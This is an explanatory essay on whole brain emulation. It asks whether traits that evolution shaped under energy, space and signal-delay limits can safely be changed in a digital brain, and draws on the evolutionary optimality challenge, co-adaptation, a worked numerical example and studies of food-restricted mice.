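# Evolutionary constraints on the brain that a digital brain would not face

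## What constrained the brain, and what changes when it runs as software

The human brain, which has about 86 billion nerve cells, evolved in an animal with an uncertain food supply, a skull of limited size and a body prone to illness and injury. Biologists explain many of the brain's features by those limits. Whole brain emulation, the project of reproducing a particular brain in software, raises the question of whether such features are still worth having once the limits no longer apply. Here, a *constraint* is a resource demand or physical limit that prevented some brain designs from evolving. A *parameter* is a measurable feature of a brain that one could set higher or lower, such as how often its cells fire or how long a signal takes to cross it.

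### Neurons, spikes and synapses

*Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026), an essay on simulated fly brains, gives the usual simplified account of how a neuron, or nerve cell, works. The neuron adds up electrical input from other neurons and, when the total reaches a threshold, fires a brief electrical pulse called a spike. The spike travels along the axon, the fibre that carries the neuron's output, to the synapses, the contact points with other cells. There it changes the voltage of the receiving cell. Excitatory synapses push that cell towards its own threshold, and inhibitory ones hold it back.

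The current in a spike is a flow of charged atoms, mostly sodium and potassium, through ion channels, which are tiny protein valves in the cell's membrane. Afterwards the cell has to pump the atoms back. The pumps run on ATP, the molecule that supplies energy to cells, so neuroscientists measure the energy used by neural activity in ATP.

### What an emulation is, and how far the work has got

An emulation is software that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes it from a simulation, which can match a brain's outputs by any method. An emulation matches them by implementing the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. The survey gives the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. If asked about a childhood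 memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make up a plausible answer, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

The survey also sets minimum requirements for an emulation, including a complete and verified wiring map, diverse cell types, connections that grow and disappear with experience, and the chemical systems that adjust whole populations of neurons at once. No model that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed scored highly on every count, even for the smallest animals.

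Brain mapping is ahead of brain modelling. Researchers have complete wiring maps, or connectomes, of the fruit fly and of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* presented a map of a male fly's whole brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported that it contains over 166,000 neurons. For mammals, researchers have mapped only fragments. The 2025 survey describes a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex with some 120,000 neurons, and a similar piece of human cortex in which people had fully checked 104 of roughly 16,000 cells.

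To turn a wiring map into a model, someone has to supply the numbers the map lacks. In 2024 a group at Berkeley did this for the fly in the crudest workable way, by giving every neuron identical properties and scaling all the connection strengths by one constant. When they fed in artificial sugar signals, the model's activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. But as Schons points out in *Building Brains on a Computer*, most of the virtual brain was silent during the test, and the model neither flew nor learned. After the 2026 map prompted a wave of online demonstrations, Mineault felt obliged to write that "we have not uploaded flies". Lifelike movement is poor evidence that a fly's brain has been reproduced. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's wiring map to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to translate between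 them, and the fly walked very realistically.

Size is no longer the obstacle to simulating a network as large as the human brain. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of a supercomputer in Shenzhen. However, the wiring is statistical and does not match any particular person's brain. They estimated the density of connections between small blocks of tissue from brain scans, drew the strengths and delays of individual synapses from normal distributions, and left out learning.

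No human emulation exists. In November 2026, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* described a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists would collect over five years, and reported doubts about its feasibility and usefulness. In May 2026, the Allen Institute, a neuroscience institute in Seattle, estimated that a full fly or zebrafish emulation would take three to eight years and a human one a few decades.

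### The constraints

Energy is the best-measured constraint. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, the brain makes up 2 per cent of body weight but uses 20 per cent of the calories a person burns at rest. In newborns the share is 65 per cent. Signalling accounts for 80 per cent of the energy used by the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

Skull volume also constrained the brain. A human brain fits slightly fewer than 100 billion neurons into about 1.4 kilograms because primate neurons, unlike those of rodents, hardly grow as brains get bigger. A rodent brain with 100 billion neurons would weigh 45 kilograms. Brain size at birth is further limited because the baby's head must fit through the birth canal of a mother who walks upright.

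Signals travel slowly along axons, so larger brains have longer delays. A signal takes more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's. Thicker axons conduct faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and adds only about 40 per cent to its speed. Thicker axons also take up more room. If the bundle of axons between the two hemispheres thickened enough to keep delays constant as brains grew, it would push the hemispheres apart and cancel the gain.

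The constraints that infection and injury place on the brain are harder to quantify. The adult brain replaces few of the neurons it loses, so it must keep working without them. A pathogen that enters the brain can kill the host or change the host's behavior. Protection against either injury or infection takes tissue and energy that the body could have used for something else.

These pressures conflict. "If you want to improve one thing, you screw up something else," the neuroscientist Jan Karbowski told Scientific American.

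### What becomes of them on a computer

The birth canal and the skull would not limit the size of a digital brain, and its connections would not compete for physical space. Memory would still limit its size, but money can buy more memory. At eight bytes per synapse, 100 trillion synapses fill 800 terabytes. Feng and colleagues avoided storing synapses by having their software regenerate each one from a random seed whenever a spike requires it. In a test on part of the brain, this cut memory use to about 22 per cent of the baseline. An emulation of a real person could not use this method, because the person's synapses hold what they have learned and the software would have to store every one.

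A digital brain would run on electricity instead of food, and most of that electricity would go to moving data, because a conventional computer stores numbers in one place and does arithmetic in another. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026) gives the following energy figures for chips of the 7-nanometre generation, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

| Operation | Energy (picojoules) | Relative to one multiplication |
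|---|---|---|
| Add two 32-bit integers | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 1.31 | 1 |
| Read 64 bits from memory on the chip | 7.5 | 6 |
| Read 64 bits from high-bandwidth memory (HBM2) | 350 | 270 |
| Read 64 bits from ordinary main memory (DDR3/4) | 1,300 | 990 |

Published ratios of memory energy to arithmetic energy differ widely because they use different arithmetic operations as the unit. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (Lee and Bruck, 2026) divides the energy of a main-memory read by that of a floating-point operation and gets about 992. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares a similar read with a simple addition and gets about 64,000. The ratio has also grown over time. According to Lee and Bruck, a floating-point operation fell from 3.7 to 1.31 picojoules between the 45-nanometre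 and 7-nanometre generations, while a main-memory read stayed at about 1,300. Newer memory uses less energy. *RPU* (2026), a processor design paper, gives 3.44 picojoules per bit for HBM3e memory, or about 220 for 64 bits.

Suppose that every neuron in an emulation fires once a second, and that each spike requires one HBM2 read and one multiplication at every synapse it reaches. With 100 trillion synapses, the multiplications would need about 130 watts and the reads about 35,000 watts, compared with about 20 watts for a living brain. The computer would actually need a good deal more, since this rough calculation leaves out updating the neurons, traffic between machines, and cooling. Schons estimates that a human-scale run with very simple neurons would take 20,000 GPUs (the processors that also run most AI models), and that they would spend most of their time moving data.

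In this calculation, the resources needed still rise with the number of spikes, as they do in tissue. Feng and colleagues rely on most neurons being silent at most time steps, so tripling the firing rates would roughly triple the number of synapse reads. But an animal that cannot feed its brain dies, while an operator who cannot pay for the electricity can slow the emulation down or pause it.

Researchers disagree about whether brains, like chips, use more energy moving data than computing. Lee and Bruck hold that most of the brain's energy goes to computation. Their evidence is thin, because they divide 20 watts by an estimated 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, which gives the total energy per operation but not how much of it goes to computation. The figure of 80 per cent for communication in the cortex suggests the opposite, and Wu and colleagues also take long-distance signalling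 to be what uses the most energy. Neurons receive most of their input on dendrites, branching fibres that can each process their own inputs before the cell combines them. Wu and colleagues built image-recognition networks from units with several such branches, keeping the total number of adjustable values fixed. Networks with only a quarter as many units per layer, and therefore far fewer signals to send onwards, did about as well as the standard design. Branches like these may have spread in brains because sending signals along axons takes so much energy, and they could be useful on chips for the same reason.

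Axons delay signals in the brain, and a digital brain that runs on many machines has a similar delay when those machines communicate. On the Shenzhen computer, one hop across the network takes 1.07 microseconds, and a message may need several hops. Feng and colleagues hide this lag within the axonal delays they copied from biology. On average, a spike in their model is due at its target about 76 time steps after it fires, so the software can send it ahead of time while the processors do other work. If an engineer set every conduction delay close to zero, this slack would disappear and the machines would spend much more of their time waiting for one another.

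Hardware failure is the digital equivalent of injury. If a memory chip fails, the synapses stored on it are lost, much as they would be in a small stroke, but an operator with a recent copy can restore them and lose only the changes made since. Tampering is the equivalent of infection. An intruder could alter stored synapses and, unlike a virus, might know what to change. A digital brain would need access controls and backups to protect it, because biological defences such as fever don't work against malicious software.

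### The copied values

Moving a brain to a computer removes or changes the constraints but does not reset the brain's parameters. Mineault lists the parameters that a wiring map leaves out and a mechanical simulation of neurons would need: the strength and delay of each synapse, each neuron's threshold and other electrical properties, and the amounts of dozens of kinds of ion channel. To emulate a person, engineers would have to measure or infer these values for that person's brain and enter them into the simulation. Evolution and development arrived at those values while food was scarce and axons took up room, and a faithful emulation would reproduce them.

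A signal might need ten milliseconds to get from one brain region to another. In tissue, a thicker axon would have carried it faster but used more energy and space. An emulation stores the delay as a number, and changing it from ten to one requires no extra metabolic energy or brain volume. Ten may have been a *compromise value*, one that is best only because a constraint made better-performing values impractical. That would explain why we have not already evolved a shorter delay, which is the question Bostrom and Sandberg ask about every proposed enhancement. But the neurons receiving the signal may also have adjusted over a lifetime to a ten-millisecond delay, and would misfire if the signal arrived after one. The stored number is the same in both cases, so an engineer cannot tell from it alone whether it is safe to change.

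## The argument that a vanished cost makes a trait safe to change

An engineer who wants to shorten that delay, or change any other copied value, needs a reason to expect an improvement. The debate over human enhancement supplies one. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) is about when a drug or a genetic change is likely to make a healthy person better off. Evolution has produced systems more complex than anything engineers have designed, and doctors often do harm even when they are only trying to repair these systems. For any proposed improvement, Bostrom and Sandberg therefore ask why we have not already evolved it. They call this question the *evolutionary optimality challenge*. If nobody has a plausible answer, the change may well have an unnoticed drawback, and they advise great caution.

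### Three kinds of answer

Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, revised the argument and grouped the satisfactory answers under three headings.

The first is *altered tradeoffs*. A trait may have been the best available under ancestral conditions that have since changed. Some resources have become plentiful, as food has in rich countries. Some demands have also changed. An office worker has to concentrate on a spreadsheet for hours, whereas a hunter-gatherer had to watch for predators and enemies.

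In cases of *evolutionary incapacity*, the change would have helped our ancestors too, but evolution could not produce it or has not had time to. No animal could grow a silicon chip, for example. The appendix may survive because evolution would have to shrink it gradually, and a smaller appendix gets infected more easily than a large one. The ability to digest milk in adulthood has been spreading for 5,000 to 10,000 years but has reached only about 35 per cent of adults.

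*Value discordance* covers changes that a person may want even though they would reduce the number of descendants the person leaves. Contraception is the obvious example. A person might also want to weaken the habit of quickly taking good fortune for granted, which presumably kept our ancestors from growing complacent but makes lasting contentment difficult.

The three explanations differ in how the change would have affected our ancestors' reproduction. If it would have helped, incapacity explains its absence. If it would have hurt because of a cost that has since shrunk, the tradeoff has altered. If the person doesn't mind the harm to reproduction, or even welcomes it, the explanation is value discordance, whether or not conditions have changed. Proposals to alter an emulation rely mostly on altered tradeoffs, because moving a brain to a computer removes costs that no change of diet could.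 Some also rely on incapacity. For example, an engineer could set a conduction delay shorter than any living axon could achieve.

Bostrom and colleagues' main example of an altered tradeoff is the brain's size and energy use. Among humans, brain size correlates with cognitive ability at about 0.4. Food is now plentiful, and caesarean sections have made a larger head at birth less dangerous. Postponing growth until after birth would mean a longer childhood, which was much riskier for our ancestors than it is now. So an intervention that moderately increased brain growth in the womb, slightly extended it in infancy, or gave people more mental energy would meet the challenge. Reducing sleep would not, at least for now, because sleep has functions besides saving energy.

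The example is better evidence for the cost than for the benefit. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for about 16 per cent of the variation in ability between people. The correlation also comes from brains whose parts adjusted to one another as the whole brain grew, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if someone enlarged one region of an adult brain.

### Three premises

For an emulation, the argument comes down to three premises:

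1. A constraint, and not some function, set the parameter's present value (the *cost premise*).
2. Without the constraint, another value would serve the person better (the *gain premise*).
3. Nothing else in the brain has come to depend on the present value (the *independence premise*).

If all three hold, engineers can move the parameter to the better value without harming the person.

Bostrom and colleagues give considerable support to the cost and gain premises. Anyone who answers the challenge with an altered tradeoff has to name the cost and explain how it has changed. And if a cost was holding a parameter down, a higher value would presumably have been useful in the evolutionary sense of leaving more surviving descendants. But with unlimited energy, our ancestors might have evolved to be more vigilant and more anxious, which few people would choose. The gain premise therefore also needs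 a judgment about what is good for the person, of the kind Bostrom and colleagues make when they discuss value discordance.

Bostrom and Sandberg offer less support for the independence premise. They warn in their 2008 paper that a drug might have side effects on the body besides adjusting the intended tradeoff. Such side effects would largely disappear in an emulation, where an engineer can change one number and nothing else. The remaining danger is *co-adaptation*, meaning that other parts of the brain may be tuned to the compromise value, so that even a perfectly precise change disrupts them. Bostrom and Sandberg raise the problem of fitting new parts into evolved systems, but only for radical additions such as silicon chips or artificial blood cells.

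Bostrom and Sandberg lift the warning once someone has found one sufficient reason why a trait did not evolve, although they accept that there may be other sufficient reasons. Their rule can therefore miss problems caused by co-adaptation. Suppose a higher firing rate would have used too much energy to evolve, and the rest of the brain could not have coped with it either. Supplying more energy would remove only the first obstacle.

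Geneticists engineered a strain of laboratory mice known as "Doogie" to have better memories, and the mice also turned out to be more sensitive to pain. Even if ordinary mice have weaker memories because this saves energy, that explanation would not have helped anyone predict the greater sensitivity to pain.

### A worked example

Suppose that a parameter *x* gives an animal a benefit of 12*x* − *x*² and has an energy demand of 8*x*, in the same arbitrary units. The benefit rises more and more slowly until it peaks at *x* = 6. Subtracting the energy demand leaves 4*x* − *x*², which peaks at *x* = 2, so evolution settles on 2. On a computer that removes the energy demand, the best value is 6, and moving from 2 to 6 raises the benefit from 20 to 36.

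We can add a second trait, *y*, that has to match *x*. For instance, if *x* is the time a signal takes to arrive, *y* could be the time at which the receiving cell is most responsive. A mismatch reduces the benefit by 2(*x* − *y*)². As long as both traits can evolve, *y* follows *x*, and both settle at 2 with no mismatch. The penalty appears only when someone changes *x* without changing *y*.

| *x* | Benefit if *y* matches | Energy cost | Benefit minus cost | Benefit with no energy cost and *y* still at 2 |
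|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| 3 | 27 | 24 | 3 | 25 |
| 4 | 32 | 32 | 0 | 24 |
| 5 | 35 | 40 | −5 | 17 |
| 6 | 36 | 48 | −12 | 4 |

An engineer who knew about the energy cost but not about *y* would set *x* to 6, which would reduce the benefit from 20 to 4. The cost and gain premises are both true, but the change does serious harm. Setting *y* to 6 as well would give the full benefit of 36, but only someone who knew about *y* could do that.

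A cautious engineer might try *x* = 3 first and see the benefit rise to 25. This gain depends on squaring the mismatch, which keeps the penalty for small mismatches low. If the penalty were instead a flat 10 per unit of mismatch, moving to 3 would give 27 − 10 = 17, and any increase in *x* would leave the person worse off.

In a real brain, *y* might have come to match *x* through genetic change over many generations or through learning over one lifetime. If the match was learned, an emulation that kept learning might restore it after a period of poor performance. An inherited match would probably stay broken until someone repaired it.

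### When evolution was not optimising

The example assumes that evolution found the best value of *x* under the energy cost, which it may not have done. Powell and Buchanan (2011) object in *Breaking Evolution's Chains* that the challenge depends on a "strong adaptationist" view of evolution, which overrates how close natural selection brings organisms to the best design. Selection can be slow. By Bostrom and Sandberg's figures, a recessive mutation that raises reproductive success by 0.1 per cent takes 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years, to spread from 0.01 per cent of a population to half of it.

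Bostrom and colleagues reply that they are looking for where evolution falls short. If they overestimate evolution, their test will raise too many false alarms, so a change that passes deserves more confidence.

That is a fair defence of the challenge as a source of warnings. It is less help to someone who wants to change an emulation, because the cost premise uses optimality as evidence for a change. It assumes that the parameter was at its best under the cost, and infers that its best value must be higher without the cost. If the parameter was never at its best, the inference can fail. Suppose an accident of history had left *x* stuck at 7. An engineer who knew only that energy used to be scarce would raise it to 8, and the benefit would fall from 35 to 32, when the right change was to lower *x* to 6.

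Powell and Buchanan also argue that the reason a trait evolved is indirect and possibly misleading evidence about what will happen if someone changes it. They would look instead at cause and effect in the developing organism. This seems right for the independence premise, because whether a change breaks something depends on what relies on the trait's present value, not on what produced that value. In a later version of their argument, however, they find a "kernel of truth" in appeals to the wisdom of nature and call for cautionary rules of their own.

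### When several costs bind at once

Removing one cost may change little if others remain, depending on how they combine. If the energy cost of 8 per unit in the example were really 5 for energy and 3 for space, making energy free would move the best value of *x* from 2 to 4.5, more than half of the way to 6. But if there were a hard limit, such as a skull with no room for an *x* above 2.2, making energy free would move the best value only to 2.2, and the benefit would rise by less than 2 units.

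The number of neurons in the brain may be a case like this. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints a list from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which names skull volume and metabolism as the most obvious limits on neuron number and adds cooling, development time and signal delays for larger brains. Feeding a living person better would relax only one of these limits. An emulation avoids several at once, so the objection has less force there than against most medical enhancements. It still has some force, because the emulation keeps the signal delays copied from the brain until someone changes those too.

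### When a cost has acquired a use

Scarcity itself may have encouraged co-adaptation, which would be more troubling for the argument. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2026) argues that pressure to save energy and materials led brains to evolve to use whatever properties their cells already had, including chemical pathways closely related to those of metabolism. In her example, a forearm used for signalling carries one bit of information if only "up" and "down" count. It carries far more if its exact angle counts, but the code is then hard to transfer to an object that doesn't move like an arm.

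Computer designers, by contrast, spend resources on keeping irrelevant properties from interfering with the calculation, for example by installing fans so that heat does not disturb the electronics. There was no selective pressure for a similar separation in the brain, so Chirimuuta expects no clear division between the properties of brain tissue that contribute to thought and those that only keep cells alive. Her argument requires only that very wasteful designs could not have survived, not that the brain is optimal.

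If this is right, evidence that a trait arose because of a cost can count against the premise that nothing else depends on it. Suppose a signal is slow because a thicker axon would have taken too much space and energy. The delay is then present in every generation, and any circuit that can use it to time something has an advantage over one that must build a timer. The longer and more tightly the constraint applied, the more opportunity other parts of the brain had to use its effects.

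This general expectation doesn't show that any particular parameter has acquired a use. Chirimuuta herself cites an extremely simplified model of part of the visual cortex that performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one, so some biological detail is evidently dispensable. She also draws a much stronger conclusion, that digital hardware cannot feasibly reproduce the brain's full abilities, in which case there would be no human emulation to adjust. One can doubt that conclusion and still take her argument as a reason to check each parameter for uses unrelated to the original cost.

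### What the lists of digital advantages assume

Writers on digital minds have often treated biological limits simply as handicaps. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, observes that the human brain works in a way "suited to the constraints of biology", and includes boredom, mental fatigue and burnout among the problems an emulation could overcome. Bostrom lists ten advantages of digital minds, five in hardware and five in software. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, whereas a microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second. Axons carry signals at no more than 120 metres a second, millions of times slower than light. Because neurons are unreliable, the brain must use several elements to encode one bit, and people tire after a few hours of work.

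Both writers ask what digital minds could do, including ones that engineers design from scratch. Unlike a copied human brain, a new design has no old values for its parts to depend on. For the copy, whether the independence premise matters depends on how engineers exploit the advantage. Running a whole emulation ten times faster shortens all its internal delays by the same factor, so the relative timing of its parts stays the same. Cutting only the conduction delays would upset that timing. Similarly, Sotala describes two remedies for fatigue, both from earlier work by Carl Shulman. One is to save a copy of the emulation while it is rested and replace the tired version with it. This changes no parameters, though the replacement would not remember the work. The other is to edit out the neural effects of boredom and fatigue, which is safe only if those effects do nothing else that the person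 needs.

Sotala does not argue for that last condition. He considers what could go wrong when a mind alters its own motives, such as delusions that make it feel successful, but not what boredom might be for. Bostrom's list has a similar gap where he suggests adding neurons to an area of an emulated cortex. New neurons in a growing brain form their connections as the rest of the brain develops around them, but in an adult emulation someone would have to decide what to connect them to.

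Both writers propose to find out by experiment. Bostrom notes that it would be easy to try making neurons more or less excitable in an emulation, and far harder in a living brain. Sotala imagines testing thousands or even millions of altered copies intensively over a long period and discarding the harmful or useless alterations. Such trials could reveal an unpredicted dependence if the tests measured the right thing. An emulation that never got bored might do very well on a test of sustained work and still persist with tasks it should abandon. Sotala also concedes that many of the advantages depend on digital minds being easy to understand and modify, and a brain full of co-adapted parts would be difficult to understand or modify.

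## How to tell a compromise from a functional optimum

In the worked example, the trait's energy use kept *x* at 2. A second trait that uses no energy and has a benefit of 4*x* − *x*², equal to the first trait's benefit minus the loss from its energy use, would also settle at 2. The first trait's value is a compromise, while the second's is a functional optimum, the value that works best even when nothing is scarce. Biologists can investigate which kind of value a trait has in five ways. The table shows what each would reveal about the first trait, whose partner *y* has to match it.

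| Method | Result in the example | Premise it mainly bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate the best value with and without the cost | *x* should be 2 with the cost and 6 without it | Cost |
| Compare species that face different costs | A species that pays 4 per unit has *x* = 4 and *y* = 4 | Cost |
| Raise or lower the cost in a living animal | If the cost rises to 10, *x* falls to 1 | Cost |
| Change the parameter itself | Setting *x* to 6 lowers the benefit from 20 to 4 | Gain and independence |
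| Delete the cost in a simulation and let everything readjust | *x* and *y* both reach 6, and the benefit reaches 36 | Gain |

### Calculating the best value

Młynarski (2025), in *Origins and objectives of computational diversity in sensory populations*, sets out the steps of an optimality model. Researchers guess what a system is for, choose the parameters that matter, calculate which values do the job best, and compare them with measurements. Where resources are limited, they maximise

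*U* = *U*<sub>obj</sub> − *λC*,

where *U*<sub>obj</sub> is performance, *C* is the use of resources and *λ* is how heavily that use counts. Setting *λ* to zero gives the prediction for a world without the cost. If the measured value is close to the prediction with the cost and far from the one without it, the cost premise gains support.

Barta and Kostal (2024), in *Shared input and recurrency in neural networks for metabolically efficient information transmission*, modelled a small patch of cortex with 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory neurons. Neurons that share inputs also share random fluctuations, which makes their combined signal less reliable. Inhibitory feedback reduces these shared fluctuations, but the network then needs more excitatory input, and so more ATP, to produce the same output. An intermediate strength of feedback gave the most information per unit of energy. When the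 neurons shared very little input, strong feedback could make their combined output noisier, so removing the energy limit would not by itself be a reason to strengthen the feedback.

A more ambitious model covers fly embryos, in which the activity of four "gap genes" indicates each nucleus's position between head and tail. A nucleus can make only about 6,000 protein molecules from each gene, so the signal is noisy. In *Deriving a genetic regulatory network from an optimization principle*, Sokolowski, Gregor and colleagues (2023) fixed such limits at measured or estimated values and searched for the settings of more than 50 other parameters that would convey the most information about position. The best network closely reproduced the real pattern of gene activity and conveyed about 4.2 bits, compared with 4.3 in real embryos. Without the limits, the network could convey about 6 bits, enough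 to identify each of the model's 70 nuclei without error, but the embryo would have to develop more slowly or use more energy.

This is good evidence that molecular limits shaped the network, but much weaker evidence that a fly would benefit from their removal. The fly's 4.3 bits are already enough for the next step of development, which lays down the stripes that become body segments. An optimality model can show that lifting a limit would increase whatever quantity the modeller chose to maximise, but it doesn't show that the animal has any use for the increase, which the gain premise requires.

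The choice of quantity also affects the prediction. *Bayesian efficient coding* compares the measured response of one type of visual neuron with a family of ideal response curves, which differ in how heavily they penalise large errors. If no reasonable choice fits, the modeller can always add another cost. *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience* (2020) points out that assuming a hidden cost can make a system that seemed to perform badly look optimal.

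### The dispute over adaptive stories

In *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticized biologists for dividing organisms into separate traits, making up an adaptive story for each, and accepting any story that was plausible. When a trait looked imperfect, they argued, biologists blamed a trade-off with some other trait, so that even imperfection counted as a product of adaptation.

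In "The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm", Gould and Lewontin argued that many biological traits are by-products or accidents, and that a trait's present use may not explain its origin. Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces between the arches that hold up a dome. Anyone who puts a dome on arches gets them, but in St Mark's in Venice they carry mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had planned the building around them.

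Their criticism applies directly to the cost premise, since "energy was scarce" can explain almost any low value. The spandrels also give a reason to be cautious about the independence premise, because they began as a by-product of the arches, but removing them now would destroy the mosaics.

In a 1990 paper defending optimality models, Geoffrey Parker and John Maynard Smith argued that the models are not meant to prove that natural selection produces the best solutions. A modeller assumes optimality to test more specific ideas about what a trait is for and what limits it. When a prediction fails, the modeller revises those ideas.

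But the cost premise needs evidence that a parameter was near its best value under the cost, and a method that assumes optimality can't provide that evidence. The assumption is safer for traits with an obvious connection to evolutionary success. Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality models and the test of adaptationism*, note that modellers tend to study such traits, including feeding behaviour and sex ratios. The conduction delay of one bundle of axons has a much less obvious connection to evolutionary success.

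### Measuring how close a system is to its optimum

Researchers can measure how strongly the data support optimality instead of assuming it. A method that Młynarski developed with Hledík, Sokolowski and Tkačik in 2021 treats an optimality theory as a prior, a set of expectations about a parameter before anyone looks at the data. Each value of the parameter gets a prior probability proportional to *e*<sup>*βU*</sup>, where *U* is the value's utility according to the theory. When *β* is zero, all values are equally likely and the theory has no influence. As *β* grows, the prior narrows around the predicted optimum. The researchers then find the *β* that makes the measurements most probable.

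In the example, *U* is 4*x* − *x*², so the prior is a bell curve centred on 2. If *x* can be anything from 0 to 12 and *β* is 2, the prior makes a measurement of 2.3 about eight times as probable as it would be if all values were equally likely. It makes a measurement of 4 about 300 times less probable than it would be if all values were equally likely, so that result would count heavily against the theory.

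A statistical test of optimality is most useful for complicated systems. According to a talk abstract on the seminar site World Wide, judging whether a real system is "close to" an optimum becomes hard as models gain parameters and several different solutions turn out to be equally good. A match with a vague prediction also counts for less in a statistical test. *Representational untangling by the firing rate nonlinearity in V1 simple cells* examined the theory that cells in the visual cortex transmit as much information as possible. Three out of four recorded cells had firing thresholds in the range the theory allows, but the range had no lower limit, so the match was not statistically significant.

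Even a perfect score would not distinguish a compromise from a functional optimum. The two traits at the start of this section, one with an energy penalty and one without, have the same *U*, so they would get the same result. Telling them apart requires measuring the penalty independently or seeing what happens when it changes.

### Comparing animals that face different costs

Comparing species can test whether scarce energy set a parameter. If it did, species that have a richer diet or need less energy to build the same part should have a different value, and an optimality model can predict the size of the difference. But species also differ in many other ways that could affect the value. Close relatives also inherit similar values from a common ancestor, so ten related species may provide little more evidence than one.

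A comparison within one animal avoids both problems. Młynarski describes recordings from thousands of neurons across a single retina. Each neuron compares the light at the centre of its patch of the visual field with the light around it (the surround). Neurons that view the dim lower part of the visual field, where noise is worst, had broad, diffuse surrounds, while those that view the brighter upper part had sharp ones. An optimality model had predicted this pattern. Noise varied here, not energy, but the same reasoning would apply to energy use.

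Comparing species reveals little about whether traits are independent, because each species' other traits have had time to adapt. In the example, the species that gets energy more easily has *x* = 4 and a benefit of 32. An engineer who copied its *x* into a brain where *y* is still 2 would get a benefit of only 24.

### Making energy scarce for a living cortex

Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022), in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, changed the energy constraint by restricting the food of adult male mice for two to three weeks, until they weighed 85 per cent of their normal weight. The researchers then recorded from excitatory neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of cortex to process signals from the eyes, while the mice watched films of natural scenes. The mice ate until they were full before each recording, so that the results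 would reflect long-term scarcity and not momentary hunger.

The excitatory current entering these neurons was 29 per cent smaller than in well-fed mice. A cell uses one ATP molecule to pump out three sodium ions, so the researchers calculated that the synapses' use of ATP was also 29 per cent lower. They confirmed with a fluorescent ATP sensor that the cortex was using energy more slowly. Yet the neurons fired as often as those in well-fed mice.

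Recordings from brain slices showed how the neurons saved energy. Current enters them mainly through channels called AMPA receptors, and each open channel conducted 37 per cent less. Two other changes made up for the weaker input. The neurons' electrical resistance rose by 22 per cent, so a given current changed their voltage more, and their resting voltage moved 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the firing threshold.

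These adjustments kept the average firing rate the same but made the neurons more sensitive to random voltage fluctuations. A neuron in the visual cortex typically responds best to edges at a particular angle, a preference called orientation tuning. In the food-restricted mice, weak responses to other angles set off spikes more often, while strong responses produced fewer spikes than usual, so the tuning became 32 per cent broader.

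The loss of precision affected what the mice could see. A computer program using the neurons' activity could distinguish an outdoor scene from the inside of a cage equally well in both groups, but it was worse at distinguishing similar scenes in the food-restricted mice. The researchers also trained mice to swim towards a hidden platform marked by stripes at a certain angle. When the wrong stripes differed from the right ones by 10 degrees, both groups did equally well. At 7.5 degrees the food-restricted mice did worse, and at 5 degrees, where both groups struggled, there was no significant difference.

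Fat cells release the hormone leptin in proportion to body fat, and the food-restricted mice had less of it. Ten days of extra leptin returned both their orientation tuning and the program's ability to distinguish similar scenes to normal. The researchers did not report whether leptin also improved performance in the maze.

The experiment shows that this part of the cortex gives up precision to save energy. The hormone leptin was enough to restore precision, so the neurons had not simply run out of fuel. If human brains work the same way, an emulation of an underfed person would keep saving energy, however much electricity was available, until someone changed its simulated leptin signal.

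The unchanged firing rate suggests that other functions depend on the average rate, which would make the independence premise doubtful for that parameter. Padamsey and colleagues attribute about 57 per cent of the energy that grey matter uses for electrical signalling to excitatory synaptic currents, and 23 per cent to spikes. Reducing the synaptic currents by 29 per cent therefore saves roughly 17 per cent of the total. Because fewer spikes also cause fewer synaptic currents, the saving would have been similar if all the neurons had fired about a fifth less often, but instead the rate held steady and precision fell.

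The experiment doesn't show that a brain with more energy than normal would see more precisely, because it made energy scarcer but never more plentiful than usual, and only food-restricted mice received leptin. Suppose the benefit of *x* in the example rose as before up to *x* = 2 and then stayed at 20. *x* would still evolve to 2, and raising the energy cost from 8 to 10 would still lower it to 1, but removing that cost would bring no improvement. An experiment that only tightens the constraint gives the same result whether the benefit levels off at *x* = 2 or keeps rising until *x* = 6.

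Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2024), in *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, repeated much of the work with female mice. Females needed a 39 per cent cut in food to reach the same relative weight loss that males reached with a 27 per cent cut.

| Change under food restriction | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| Leptin in the blood | −72% | −28% (not significant) |
| ATP use in visual cortex | −24% | −12% (not significant) |
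| Orientation selectivity | −27% | −13% (not significant) |

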